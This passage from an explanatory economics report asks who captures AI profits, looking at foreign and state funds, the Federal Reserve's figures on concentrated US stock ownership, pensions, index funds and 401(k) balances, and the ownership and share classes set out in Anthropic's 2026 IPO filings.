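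### Owners and workers in other countries

It is hard to tell which countries the foreign shareholders come from. The US Treasury surveys foreign holdings by country, but it generally assigns a share to the place where the fund or custodian is based. The Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Ireland rank near the top for that reason, though much of the money invested through them comes from elsewhere. Public funds are easier to trace.

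Norway's state fund invests the country's oil and gas income and owns, on average, about 1.5% of every listed company in the world, including more than 1% of Nvidia. One percent of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit is $653 million, or about $117 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. That is nearly as much as the figure for Americans, which is about $130 each if they own 68% of the company. Norway also shares the money differently, because the fund belongs to the state, which may spend about 3% of the fund's value each year on the public budget. A Norwegian who loses a job has the same claim on the fund as anyone else.

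Canadians and Australians own American shares through their pensions. The Canada Pension Plan invests compulsory contributions from more than 20 million current and former workers, with a large part of the money in the United States. Australian employers must pay 12% of wages into retirement accounts, which invest much of it in foreign shares. People in both countries build up a claim on AI profits as they work, so the young and the long-term unemployed have the smallest claims.

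Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi have large state funds with American holdings, though they disclose much less than Norway. Most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign workers, so a clerk from Kerala who loses an office job in Dubai has no claim on the fund that may have gained from that job loss.

A country can be home to a leading AI company without owning most of it. Foreigners own roughly 70% of TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of Nvidia's chips. The largest entry on its share register, about a fifth of the company, represents the depositary receipts that trade in New York. Taiwan's government holds about 6.4% through its National Development Fund. The government's share of TSMC's NT$763 billion profit for the third quarter of 2026 was about NT$49 billion ($1.5 billion), or some $65 for each person in Taiwan. Taiwan also gains from TSMC's wages and taxes, regardless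 of who owns the stock.

In South Korea, foreign investors held more than half of SK hynix and about half of Samsung Electronics in 2025. The National Pension Service, which covers most Korean workers, held about 7% of each. If it still holds 7% of SK hynix, its share of the company's third-quarter net profit was about 2.8 trillion won ($2.1 billion). Korean law sets pensions by formula, so this profit helps keep the fund solvent but does not by itself raise anyone's monthly payment.

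SK hynix's largest shareholder, with about 20%, is SK Square, a listed holding company. Another listed holding company, SK Inc., owns about 30% of SK Square, and the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, owns about 18% of SK Inc. This chain gives him control of SK hynix and about 1% of its profits (20% × 30% × 18%).

Countries such as India and the Philippines sell the kind of work that AI does but own almost none of the companies that supply AI. The two countries employ millions of people in call centres, software services and outsourced office work. India's main retirement fund for private-sector employees invests domestically, mostly in bonds, and few households in either country own American shares. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the savings go to the bank's owners and customers and to the software's suppliers, nearly all of whom are outside the Philippines.

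If Nvidia repeated its latest quarterly profit for a year, it would earn about $10.70 per share. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job paying $6,000 a year would then need about 560 shares for her part of the profit to equal her lost pay. In January 2026, before the profits doubled, those shares cost about $105,000, more than 17 years of her salary.

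## How is stock ownership divided among American households?

Americans own roughly two-thirds of the stock in listed US companies. The Federal Reserve publishes two sets of figures on how that stock is split among households. The Survey of Consumer Finances comes out every three years. A quarterly estimate divides national totals among groups of households, and most headlines about the richest 1% come from it.

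### The survey and the quarterly accounts

The Survey of Consumer Finances covers what American families earn, own and owe. The Federal Reserve has run it in its modern form since 1989 and released the 2025 results in October 2026. A random sample would include very few multimillionaires, so the Fed uses tax data to find and interview extra wealthy families, then gives each a smaller weight in the totals. It interviewed about 4,600 families in 2022. The survey excludes people on Forbes magazine's list of the 400 richest Americans, so it misses Jensen Huang, Jeff Bezos and most other large individual owners of technology companies.

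Each quarter the Fed estimates how much stock all households own together, but this total doesn't show who owns it. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes how its staff use the survey to divide the total among groups. They first adjust the survey's categories to match those in the national totals. They then estimate each group's holdings for every quarter between surveys, and project them forward from the most recent one. Finally, they calculate each group's share of the holdings and apply it to the national total. If households own $60 trillion of stock and a group's projected share is 10%, the accounts show that group with $6 trillion. The Fed also adds an estimate for the Forbes 400.

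The latest quarterly figures appear to rest on the 2022 survey and a model of what has happened since, because they came out on September 18, 2026, three weeks before the 2025 survey was released. Last time, the Fed took about two months to add a new survey to the accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page. On the same timetable, a revision would arrive in December 2026.

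### Who held the stock in mid-2026

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of what the Fed calls "corporate equities and mutual fund shares", and the poorer half held 0.6%, according to *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026). The top 1% had $32.9 trillion, which *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) splits almost evenly between the top 0.1% and the rest of the group. The top 0.1% contains 136,779 households, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which implies about 137 million households nationwide.

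| Households, ranked by wealth | Number | Stocks and funds | Share of total | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 0.14 million | $16.2 trillion | 25% | $118 million |
| Next 0.9% | 1.2 million | $16.7 trillion | 26% | $13.6 million |
| Next 9% | 12.3 million | $24.0 trillion | 37% | $1.95 million |
| Next 40% | 54.7 million | about $7.3 trillion | 11% | $134,000 |
| Bottom half | 68.4 million | $0.37 trillion | 0.6% | $5,500 |

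*The figures for the next 40% are what remains after subtracting the other groups.*

The richest tenth of American households holds about 88% of all household-owned stock. The top 0.1% holds 43 times as much as the bottom half.

This pattern arises partly because the Fed ranks households by wealth. People with a great deal of stock are wealthy because of it, so the ranking itself places them at the top. But other assets are less concentrated under the same ranking. Duprey found that the top 1% has 14 times the net worth of the bottom half and 88 times the stock. Stock in this category equals more than half of the top group's net worth and about 9% of the bottom half's.

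### The record quarter

American household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion between April and June 2026, to $195.9 trillion, and stocks accounted for $10.7 trillion of the increase, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. Stocks had already reached a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, Axios reported.

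The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom 50%* shows that the holdings of the bottom half of households rose from $314 billion to $374 billion in the quarter. The matching series for the 90th to 99th percentiles shows a rise from $20.6 trillion to $24.0 trillion. The bottom half's holdings grew slightly faster, by 19% against 17%, but its gain averaged $880 per household, compared with $280,000 for the wealthier group. If the top 1%'s stock also rose by 17%, that group gained about $4.7 trillion, or some $3.5 million per household.

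These estimated gains don't show which households gained most from AI. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out to Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks. The Fed therefore estimates the same return for a retiree who owns only electric utility shares as for an Nvidia engineer who never sold any Nvidia shares. If rich households own a disproportionate share of AI stocks, as the founders of AI companies do, the true gains were more unequal than the estimates.

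Stock ownership was already concentrated in a small number of households before the AI boom raised the value of their shares. The top 1% of households held 42.7% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in 1989, 39.3% in mid-2001 and 52.4% in mid-2019, according to a Federal Reserve series that ends in early 2024. The share held by the 40% of households just above the middle fell from a peak of 21.2% in 2002 to 11.0% in 2019 and was 11.6% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

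### What the 2025 survey adds

The survey is a better guide than group totals to what an ordinary family owns. It found that overall stock ownership has fallen slightly since 2022, to 56% of families, and that direct ownership of individual companies' shares fell from 21% to 19%. Direct ownership had jumped from 15.2% in 2019, and the Fed thinks some of that jump was temporary, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026).

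Among families that own stock directly, the median holding rose by 83% after inflation, from $16,400 to $30,000. Rising share prices explain much of this, but not necessarily all of it. If five families own shares worth $1,000, $5,000, $16,400, $30,000 and $200,000, and the first two sell everything, the median among the remaining owners rises from $16,400 to $30,000, although nobody has become richer. The Beren article suggests that small holders leaving the market probably raised the actual median in the same way.

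Higher-income families are much more likely to own stock, and those that do own much more of it. In 2022, 34% of families in the bottom half by income owned any stock, so the median family in that half owned none, according to Beren (2026), in *58% of Americans Own Stocks*. Among the families in that half that did own stock, the median holding was $12,600. In the top tenth, 95% of families owned stock, and the median holding among them was $608,000. The value of families' stock rose in every income group between 2022 and 2025, roughly in line with the market.

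A 17% gain, like the one in the second quarter of 2026, would add about $2,100 to a $12,600 holding. That is less than two weeks of median pay for full-time workers, which was $1,251 a week in the same quarter.

The bottom half of households by income includes retired people with modest pensions and large savings, while the bottom half by wealth can include a well-paid young doctor with student debt. This is one reason the survey's income groups look less unequal than the wealth groups in the quarterly accounts.

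The 18 million households headed by someone aged 75 or over had a median net worth of $504,000 in 2025, up 37% in three years and higher than any other age group's, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* Over the same period, the youngest families' wealth fell, while the median for the richest tenth of families rose by 31% to $3.6 million, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). These figures include homes, which matter more than stock to most families, but the stock market's rise helped older owners most.

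Families' finances also differ by education. Median net worth among families without a high-school diploma fell 55% between the two surveys, according to 24/7 Wall St., which publishes Beren. That group is small, so its median can swing widely from one survey to the next. Gallup, which polls individual adults, also finds that stock ownership rises with education and income. Its *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* reports that 62% of adults owned stock in 2025. The figure dropped to 58% in April 2026, according to a Motley Fool article on the site of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. Ownership may have narrowed a little during a boom in share prices, though a four-point gap between two polls is not strong evidence.

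Stock ownership also varies widely by race. In 2022, 66% of White families owned stock, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families, according to the Pew Research Center. Among families that owned stock, the median holding was worth $67,800 for White families, $24,500 for Hispanic families and $16,500 for Black families.

### What the quarterly category leaves out

The top 1%'s 50.9% share is of all "corporate equities," which the Federal Reserve notes include private corporations as well as listed ones, so it is not their share of Nvidia. A family that owns an incorporated car dealership counts as a stockholder, as does an early investor in an AI lab that has not yet listed. Partnerships and other businesses without a corporate form are counted separately. Rich households own most of the valuable private companies, so including those companies probably makes the top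 1%'s share of the listed market look larger than it is.

The category also omits stock that many workers hold through workplace retirement plans. The Fed counts 401(k)s and similar workplace accounts as pension entitlements, whatever they invest in, but it includes individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people open for themselves, in ordinary household holdings. Suppose a warehouse manager has $40,000 of stock funds in her employer's 401(k), none of which counts in the table above. If she loses her job and moves the money to an IRA, all of it counts, although she has bought no new stock. Part of the decline in the upper-middle group's share since 2002 may reflect saving through workplace plans.

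Workplace retirement accounts are divided less unequally than other stock. The bottom half of households has 5.2% of the money in them and the next 40% has 39.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*. The survey's stock figures include these accounts and the quarterly category does not, which is how 56% of families can own stock while the bottom half of households holds 0.6% of that category.

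Edward Wolff, an economist at New York University, used the survey to correct for both problems by counting stock in funds, trusts and retirement accounts and leaving out private businesses. He found that the richest tenth of households owned 84% of stock in 2016, compared with about 87% in the quarterly accounts. The corrections matter for estimates of the top 1%'s share, but they barely change the estimate for the bottom nine-tenths of households.

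The figure for the bottom half is the least certain. The Federal Reserve's June 2026 release put the group's share of the category at 1.1% for the first quarter, which is the source of the often-repeated "about 1%". The September release lowered that to around 0.6%. The 2025 survey probably didn't cause the revision, because it was not yet public. The difference is nearly $300 billion, which is small relative to the market but almost as much as the group's total holdings in the September release.

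### Is ownership less concentrated than it looks?

One objection is that a snapshot would show some inequality even if everyone's life followed the same course, because people build up savings as they work. The snapshot compares 25-year-olds who have just opened an account with 64-year-olds who have paid into one for decades.

Age accounts for a modest part of the concentration at the top, as a simple calculation shows. Imagine a workforce with equal numbers of people at every age from 25 to 64, who all save the same amount each year and earn 5% a year after inflation. The richest tenth, all in their sixties, would hold about 26% of the savings. The richest 1% would hold about 3%, and the poorer half, all under 45, would hold 16%. The actual figures for the quarterly category are 88%, 51% and 0.6%. A young worker who loses pay now also can't count on owning as much at 60 as a typical 60-year-old,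 because her savings would have come out of that pay.

People also move between groups. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed counts whoever is in the top 0.1% in a given quarter and doesn't follow the same households, so some of the group's growth comes from new entrants whose companies have just done well. He suspects that the recent split among the very rich reflects particular economic shocks and may not last. This matters more for whether the same families stay on top than for displaced workers, since few of them are likely to have founded such companies.

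The fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, makes a different case. Its *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States* reports that the number of households that own funds rose from 50.6 million to 76.0 million in two decades, with large increases among middle- and lower-income households. As a share of all households, ownership rose from about 45% to 56%. However, the institute's own survey report attributes the increase in mutual fund ownership over the years before 2022 to a change in method. The Investment Company Institute (2025) also found that 61% of households with mutual funds have incomes below $150,000, but about three-quarters of all American households do, so fund owners are still better off than average. More important, counting owners gives the same weight to a family with $500 in a fund and a family with $5 million.

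Neither of the Fed's sources counts Social Security, the federal pension, as wealth, though most Americans have paid into it. A benefit of $2,000 a month for 20 years is worth about $357,000 today at a discount rate of 3% after inflation, far more than the typical family has in stocks. *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, a paper by Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin first circulated in 2020, concluded that the richest Americans' share of wealth has changed little over three decades if Social Security is included. Other economists, including Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, object that nobody can sell these benefits or leave them to their children, that Congress can change them, and that a consistent count would also subtract the future taxes that pay for them.

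Catherine and his colleagues have a good argument about economic security in old age, but it matters little for who collects AI profits, because Social Security gives nobody a claim on company profits. A worker's starting benefit depends on her 35 best-paid years and on average wages across the economy, and the money comes mostly from payroll taxes. If AI moves income from wages to profits, share values tend to rise, while starting benefits grow more slowly because average wages do. A worker who loses several years of pay to AI may also lose part of her Social Security benefit.

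## Do pensions and index funds carry the gains to ordinary workers?

Retirement accounts and pensions held about a third of publicly traded American stock in 2022, and far more households have one than have a brokerage account. A warehouse worker who has never bought a share may own a little of Nvidia because part of each pay cheque goes into an index fund. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg review, reports that more than 70 pension funds had about 44% of their stock, worth $610 billion, in technology companies. It concludes that almost every American with a retirement account has become a part-owner of AI without noticing.

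It is largely correct that pensions and index funds carry the gains to ordinary workers, and this is the best evidence for the claim that workers are owners. How much a worker gains depends on the kind of plan and the size of the balance.

### How households share pension wealth

American workplace pensions come in two kinds. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the worker and usually the employer pay into an account in the worker's name, and its value rises and falls with its investments. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a set payment for life.

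The wealthiest 1% of households held about 12% of the money in defined-contribution plans in the first quarter of 2026, compared with half of the stock that households own outside these plans. The top 0.1% held 1.2% of the plan money, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the rest of the top 1% held 10.6%, according to a companion series.

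| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of defined-contribution money | Share of other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 12% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 43% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 40% | 11% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0.6% |

*Defined-contribution figures are for early 2026 and include bonds and cash. The figure for the next 9% is what remains after subtracting the other groups.*

The bottom half's 5%, divided among 68 million households, is still very little each.

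Defined-benefit pension wealth is the most evenly divided of all. The top 0.1% held 1.6% of it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), and the rest of the top 1% held 5.0%, according to another Federal Reserve series. But these figures measure the value of promised payments, so they don't show who gains when the plan's shares go up.

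### Who gets a good return

If a 401(k) earns an extra $1,000, the money belongs to the saver, who will usually owe income tax when she withdraws it.

The formula for a teacher's defined-benefit pension does not include the plan's investment returns. Suppose her plan pays 2% of final salary for each year of service. After 25 years and a final salary of $80,000, she gets $40,000 a year for life. Now suppose the plan owes $100 million in future benefits and has $90 million, a tenth of it in AI companies. If those companies' shares rise by 20%, the plan gains $1.8 million and its shortfall narrows from $10 million to $8.2 million. The teacher still gets $40,000 a year, but her school district can contribute less later, and the savings go to taxpayers or the schools.

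Investment gains do give workers with pensions some security. Anthony Randazzo, who runs the Equable Institute, a pension research group, told Fortune that a costly plan may eventually reduce future benefits or stop raising pensions with the cost of living (John, 2026, *'There is no escaping'*). A few plans also share returns directly. Wisconsin's public system raises retirees' payments after good years and can take back earlier increases after bad ones, as it did following the 2008 financial crisis.

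Most private employers have stopped offering defined-benefit plans. About 15% of private-sector workers can still join one, compared with more than 80% of state and local government employees. Taxpayers therefore usually stand to gain when these plans' investments do well.

Investment gains have been slow to lower employers' pension contributions. American public plans earned 9.4% on average in the 2026 fiscal year, above their 6.9% target, and their combined shortfall fell by $210 billion to $1.13 trillion, according to the Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). Employers still contributed a record 31.83% of payroll, because they are making up for older shortfalls and contribution rates take time to reflect returns.

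### One large fund: CalPERS

The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS) is the country's largest defined-benefit public pension, with 2.4 million members. CalPERS (2026) reported a preliminary return of 14.8% for the year to June 30, 2026, compared with the 6.8% it assumes. Its listed shares returned 24.1%. Its assets reached $637.1 billion, and its funded status, the assets as a percentage of the pensions it owes, rose from 79% to 85%.

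The eight percentage points CalPERS earned above its target came to roughly $45 billion, or more than $18,000 per member, but no member's pension formula changed as a result. CalPERS will use the year-end value of its assets to set what the state and school districts pay in 2027-28, and what cities and counties pay in 2028-29. Its board can also lower the assumed return after a good year, which makes the fund more cautious but raises the contributions employers must make now.

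The Equable Institute estimated that CalPERS had $65.2 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June, or 10.4% of its assets, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'*. A 20% rise in the value of those holdings would add about $13 billion to CalPERS's assets and raise its funded status from 85% to nearly 87%. The share was higher at Colorado's main public fund (18.7%) and Minnesota's (17.4%).

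These percentages are rough. Equable's list includes Apple and Tesla, which earn most of their money from phones and cars, and its estimate does not fully count private holdings such as pension funds' stakes in venture funds. The Los Angeles County retirement system studied its own investments and could only estimate that between 8% and 19% were related to AI, according to 赵's *如何回避AI？*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

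Public funds mostly came to own AI companies by default, because many track an index. Their AI holdings then grew as AI shares rose. In the first half of 2026, however, CalPERS sold 26% of its holdings in the seven largest technology companies, according to *CA pension funds were hedging Nvidia even before the affair* (La, 2026). CalPERS's deputy investment chief described the sale as a way to spread risk.

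### How much of an index fund is AI

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, is the most common way for a saver to own the market. In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of its value, according to *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026). Bianco's list, which follows one by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of heavy equipment. Goldman Sachs put the figure at about 40%, counting AI infrastructure companies such as chipmakers and the big cloud firms, 赵 reported. The official technology sector, which leaves out Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, made up 37%, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?*

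So a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund had $4,000 to $4,900 in companies with a large stake in AI. Much less than half of the fund's profits come from AI, though, because Amazon also makes money delivering groceries and the utilities make money heating homes. These companies' share of the fund has probably fallen since October. Bianco published his figure five days after Nvidia's record close, and AI shares had lost $6 trillion by mid-November, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

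Savers in other countries hold many of the same companies. Cambridge Associates found that American shares make up about 64% of a leading index of world stocks, up from 42% in 2010, so a Danish or Japanese worker with a global index fund has most of that money in American companies.

### How index funds came to hold SpaceX and Anthropic

Until 2026, index funds owned almost no stake in the leading AI labs, because the labs had no listed shares. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI lab xAI, listed in June, raising $86.2 billion at a valuation of $1.8 trillion. Anthropic listed on November 19.

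An index fund must buy a company once the index includes it. Each index provider sets its own waiting period, and Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Index | When a very large new company can enter |
|---|---|
| Morningstar, FTSE and Russell indexes | after about 5 trading days |
| MSCI | after about 10 trading days |
| Nasdaq-100 | after about 15 trading days if it ranks in the top 40, otherwise about three months |
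| S&P 500 | after at least 12 months, and only with positive earnings in the latest quarter and the latest four combined |

FTSE Russell and Nasdaq changed their rules in 2026 to let large companies into their indexes sooner. SpaceX joined the Russell 1000 about a week after it began trading and the Nasdaq-100 within a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Anthropic listed so close to the regular December reviews that both providers could wait for them. It is expected to join the Russell 1000 on December 11 and will join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Neither company can enter the S&P 500 until it has traded for a year.

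Most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade, known as the float. Vanguard expected Anthropic to be worth $1.0 to $1.5 trillion with a float of 5% to 7%, so the indexes would weight it by only $50 billion to $105 billion of its value. It would then make up 0.05% to 0.15% of Vanguard's fund for the whole American stock market. A saver with $10,000 in the fund would have $5 to $15 in Anthropic. If the index counted every share, she would have 14 to 20 times as much. Her holding will grow as founders, employees and early investors sell their shares, but the fund will buy those shares at the market price at the time.

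Critics such as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also object that the fast route makes index funds buy a new listing whatever the price. He cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the Nasdaq-100 will need more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares. Inquisitr puts the figure at about $6 billion, for funds with over $800 billion in assets, or about $75 for every $10,000 in such a fund. Buying on that scale can push the price up for a while, and Parekh is right that savers pay for it. For someone in a broad fund, however, the possible loss is only a few dollars, because a single lab is a small part of the fund. For the same reason, they have little to gain if the lab succeeds.

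### What a 20% rise adds to a typical 401(k)

Vanguard also runs workplace plans for about five million savers. Its yearly study, *How America Saves*, gives the median balance by age at the end of 2024. The table shows how much a 20% rise in AI companies' share prices would add to each balance, if those companies make up 48.68% of the S&P 500 and all other prices stay the same. For a fund that holds only the S&P 500, the gain is 20% of 48.68%, or 9.7% of the balance.

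| Age | Median balance | Gain if all in an S&P 500 fund | Gain in a target-date fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | $16,300 | $1,600 | $900 |
| 35–44 | $40,000 | $3,900 | $2,100 |
| 45–54 | $67,800 | $6,600 | $3,000 |
| 55–64 | $95,600 | $9,300 | $3,400 |

The usual default in a 401(k) is a target-date fund, which holds American and foreign shares and moves into bonds as the saver gets older. The last column is based on an account with 54% in American shares until the early forties, 45% at 50 and 36% at 60, which is roughly Vanguard's mix. It leaves out foreign AI companies such as TSMC, so the true gains would be somewhat larger.

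The 50-year-old's one-time gain equals about five weeks of median full-time pay ($1,251 a week) if she holds an S&P 500 fund and gains $6,600, or a little over two weeks' pay if she holds a target-date fund. To gain a full year of median pay from the same rise, she would need about $668,000 in the S&P 500 fund, ten times the median balance for her age.

The table understates what many people own because it counts one account per job. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey counts everything a family has saved for retirement. Among families aged 45 to 54 with any such savings, the median was $115,000. The same rise would add $11,200, or nine weeks' pay.

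A 20% rise is also modest by recent standards. The S&P 500 gained nearly $32 trillion in value between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early November 2026, and ten AI-related companies accounted for more than half of the increase, 凤凰网 reported. The index was worth about $34 trillion at the start, so a saver who kept $30,000 in it throughout gained roughly $28,000, at least $14,000 of it from those ten companies. The $28,000 is a substantial gain for a family that kept its jobs, but it would replace only about five months of median pay for someone who lost hers.

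### Workers with no plan, and workers who cash out

These figures cover only people who have an account. About seven in ten private-sector workers can join a retirement plan at work, and a little over half do, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among the lowest-paid quarter, about half can join and roughly a quarter do. Part-time staff and people at small firms are the most likely to have no plan, and freelancers have to set up an account on their own. The federal government has begun to seed accounts for children, but these will not help anyone already looking for work.

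Workers who lose their jobs often lose this ownership too. Employers commonly require a few years of service before the money they contribute fully belongs to the worker, so someone who leaves early forfeits part of the balance. If the account holds $7,000 or less, the plan may move it without the worker's consent to an individual retirement account. The default investment there is usually something like a money market fund, which holds no shares in AI companies. If the account holds $1,000 or less, the plan may send the worker a cheque instead.

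Many workers choose to cash out their 401(k)s when they leave a job. Yanwen Wang, Muxin Zhai and John Lynch studied 162,360 workers who left their employers between 2014 and 2016, and found that 41% withdrew cash from their 401(k) when they left. Of those, 85% emptied the account. The study covers both people who resigned and people who lost their jobs, so it doesn't give a rate for layoffs alone.

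A worker who cashes out a workplace retirement account before age 59½ generally pays a 10% penalty on top of income tax, unless she left the employer in or after the year she turned 55. A 40-year-old who withdraws $40,000 and pays federal income tax at 12% loses $4,000 to the penalty and $4,800 to tax, and keeps $31,200 before any state tax. If she had left the $40,000 invested for 25 years at 5% a year after inflation, it would have grown to about $135,000. Withdrawing may still be right if she would otherwise lose her home, but she gives up her claim on later AI profits just when she has lost her pay.

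### What a fall in AI shares would do

Nvidia's stock fell 47.5%, from a record close of $239.24 on October 6, 2026, to $125.53 on November 20, John reported. It then rose 31% in a day when the board brought back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and ended November about 36% below its peak. A 60-year-old with $95,600 in an S&P 500 fund that was 8% Nvidia would have lost about $3,600 from Nvidia's fall to November 20.

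A wider slump would hurt her far more. If every AI company in the index fell by half and the others held steady, she would lose about $23,300, nearly a quarter of her savings, or about $8,400 if she were in a target-date fund. Both estimates are optimistic because other shares would probably fall too. After the internet boom ended in 2000, the S&P 500 lost about half its value and took until 2007 to recover. A 35-year-old can wait that long and buy cheap shares in the meantime, but someone who plans to retire next year has to start selling.

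There is a reasonable argument for holding AI shares as insurance against job loss. If AI replaces a great many workers, the companies that sell it should be worth more, so a worker's shares would rise in the same circumstances that put her out of a job. But the insurance works only if she owns enough shares and their price is high when she needs the money. La reported that investors sold AI shares in early November largely because they feared regulation after the Democrats did well in the midterm elections. A worker who lost her job in October and emptied her account in late November lost much of her gain as well as her pay.

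If AI shares fell, retirees with defined-benefit pensions would keep getting their payments, and their former employers would bear the loss. If CalPERS's AI holdings lost half their value, the fund would lose about $33 billion and its funded status would drop from 85% to about 81%. Randazzo expects taxpayers and public services such as schools to bear such losses first. A laid-off Californian with no pension of her own could then face higher taxes or cuts at her children's school.

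## Who owns the AI labs?

Google's and Meta's AI labs are departments of listed companies, so they belong to the shareholders of Alphabet and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI started out private and chose who could buy a stake. OpenAI is still private. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed in November. Index funds will own very little of Anthropic directly, so most of any profit it earns will go to its other owners.

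### Anthropic's owners

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Seven chip and computing companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale.

Press reports valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, a figure that includes shares that don't exist yet. Employees hold options and stock awards that may become shares, and Amazon holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. The existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. An owner's reported percentage therefore depends on which total is used. The seven co-founders hold about 12.5% of the existing shares but only about 9% of the larger total.

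Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's existing shares and Google owns 13.4%, according to the summary of the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Owner | Shares (millions) | Share of company | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,940 | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1,770 | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders | about 1,670 | about 12.5% | $139 billion |
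| Buyers in the public offering | 1,127 | about 8.4% | $94 billion |
| Other companies in the private sale | about 190 | about 1.4% | $16 billion |
| Everyone else, including employees, venture funds and state funds | about 6,700 | about half | about $550 billion |

*Amazon's and Google's percentages leave out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale took up, which lower both slightly. The other percentages are estimates from published share counts.*

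There is no published breakdown of who owns half of Anthropic, because a prospectus has to name only directors, senior executives and owners of more than 5%. More than 400 venture investors have stakes, all below 5%, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Employees probably own a large part. Subtracting the existing shares and Amazon's unconverted notes from the larger total leaves roughly 3 billion shares, most of which are probably options and awards for staff. These shares are worth about $250 billion before subtracting what staff must pay to exercise their options. Staff also own some of the existing shares.

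Each co-founder holds between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion. The co-founders were the only existing owners who sold shares in the offering. They sold just 23.6 million in total and received about $280 million each.

### Profits and votes

Anthropic has five classes of share, which its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as part of a "novel" structure.

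| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9% between them |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | None | 50.1% |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |

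Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and he would lose control if he gave enough of them away. If Anthropic's seven founders all gave away 80% of their shares, their claim on profits would fall from about 12.5% to 2.5%, but their Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. A founder who gave away 98% would keep a say in how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders.

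Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors, and a trust elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Amazon and Google have a claim on 28% of the profits but no general vote. If either sells shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain a vote, but all Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes.

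Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, so an owner gets cash only by selling, at whatever price other investors will pay.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. Displaced workers might be among those people, but the duty does not entitle them to any money, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

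Weak voting rights haven't cost investors much in the past. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that unequal votes cause higher returns, because founders with unusually good companies may find it easier to insist on control.

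### What Amazon and Google own, and for whom

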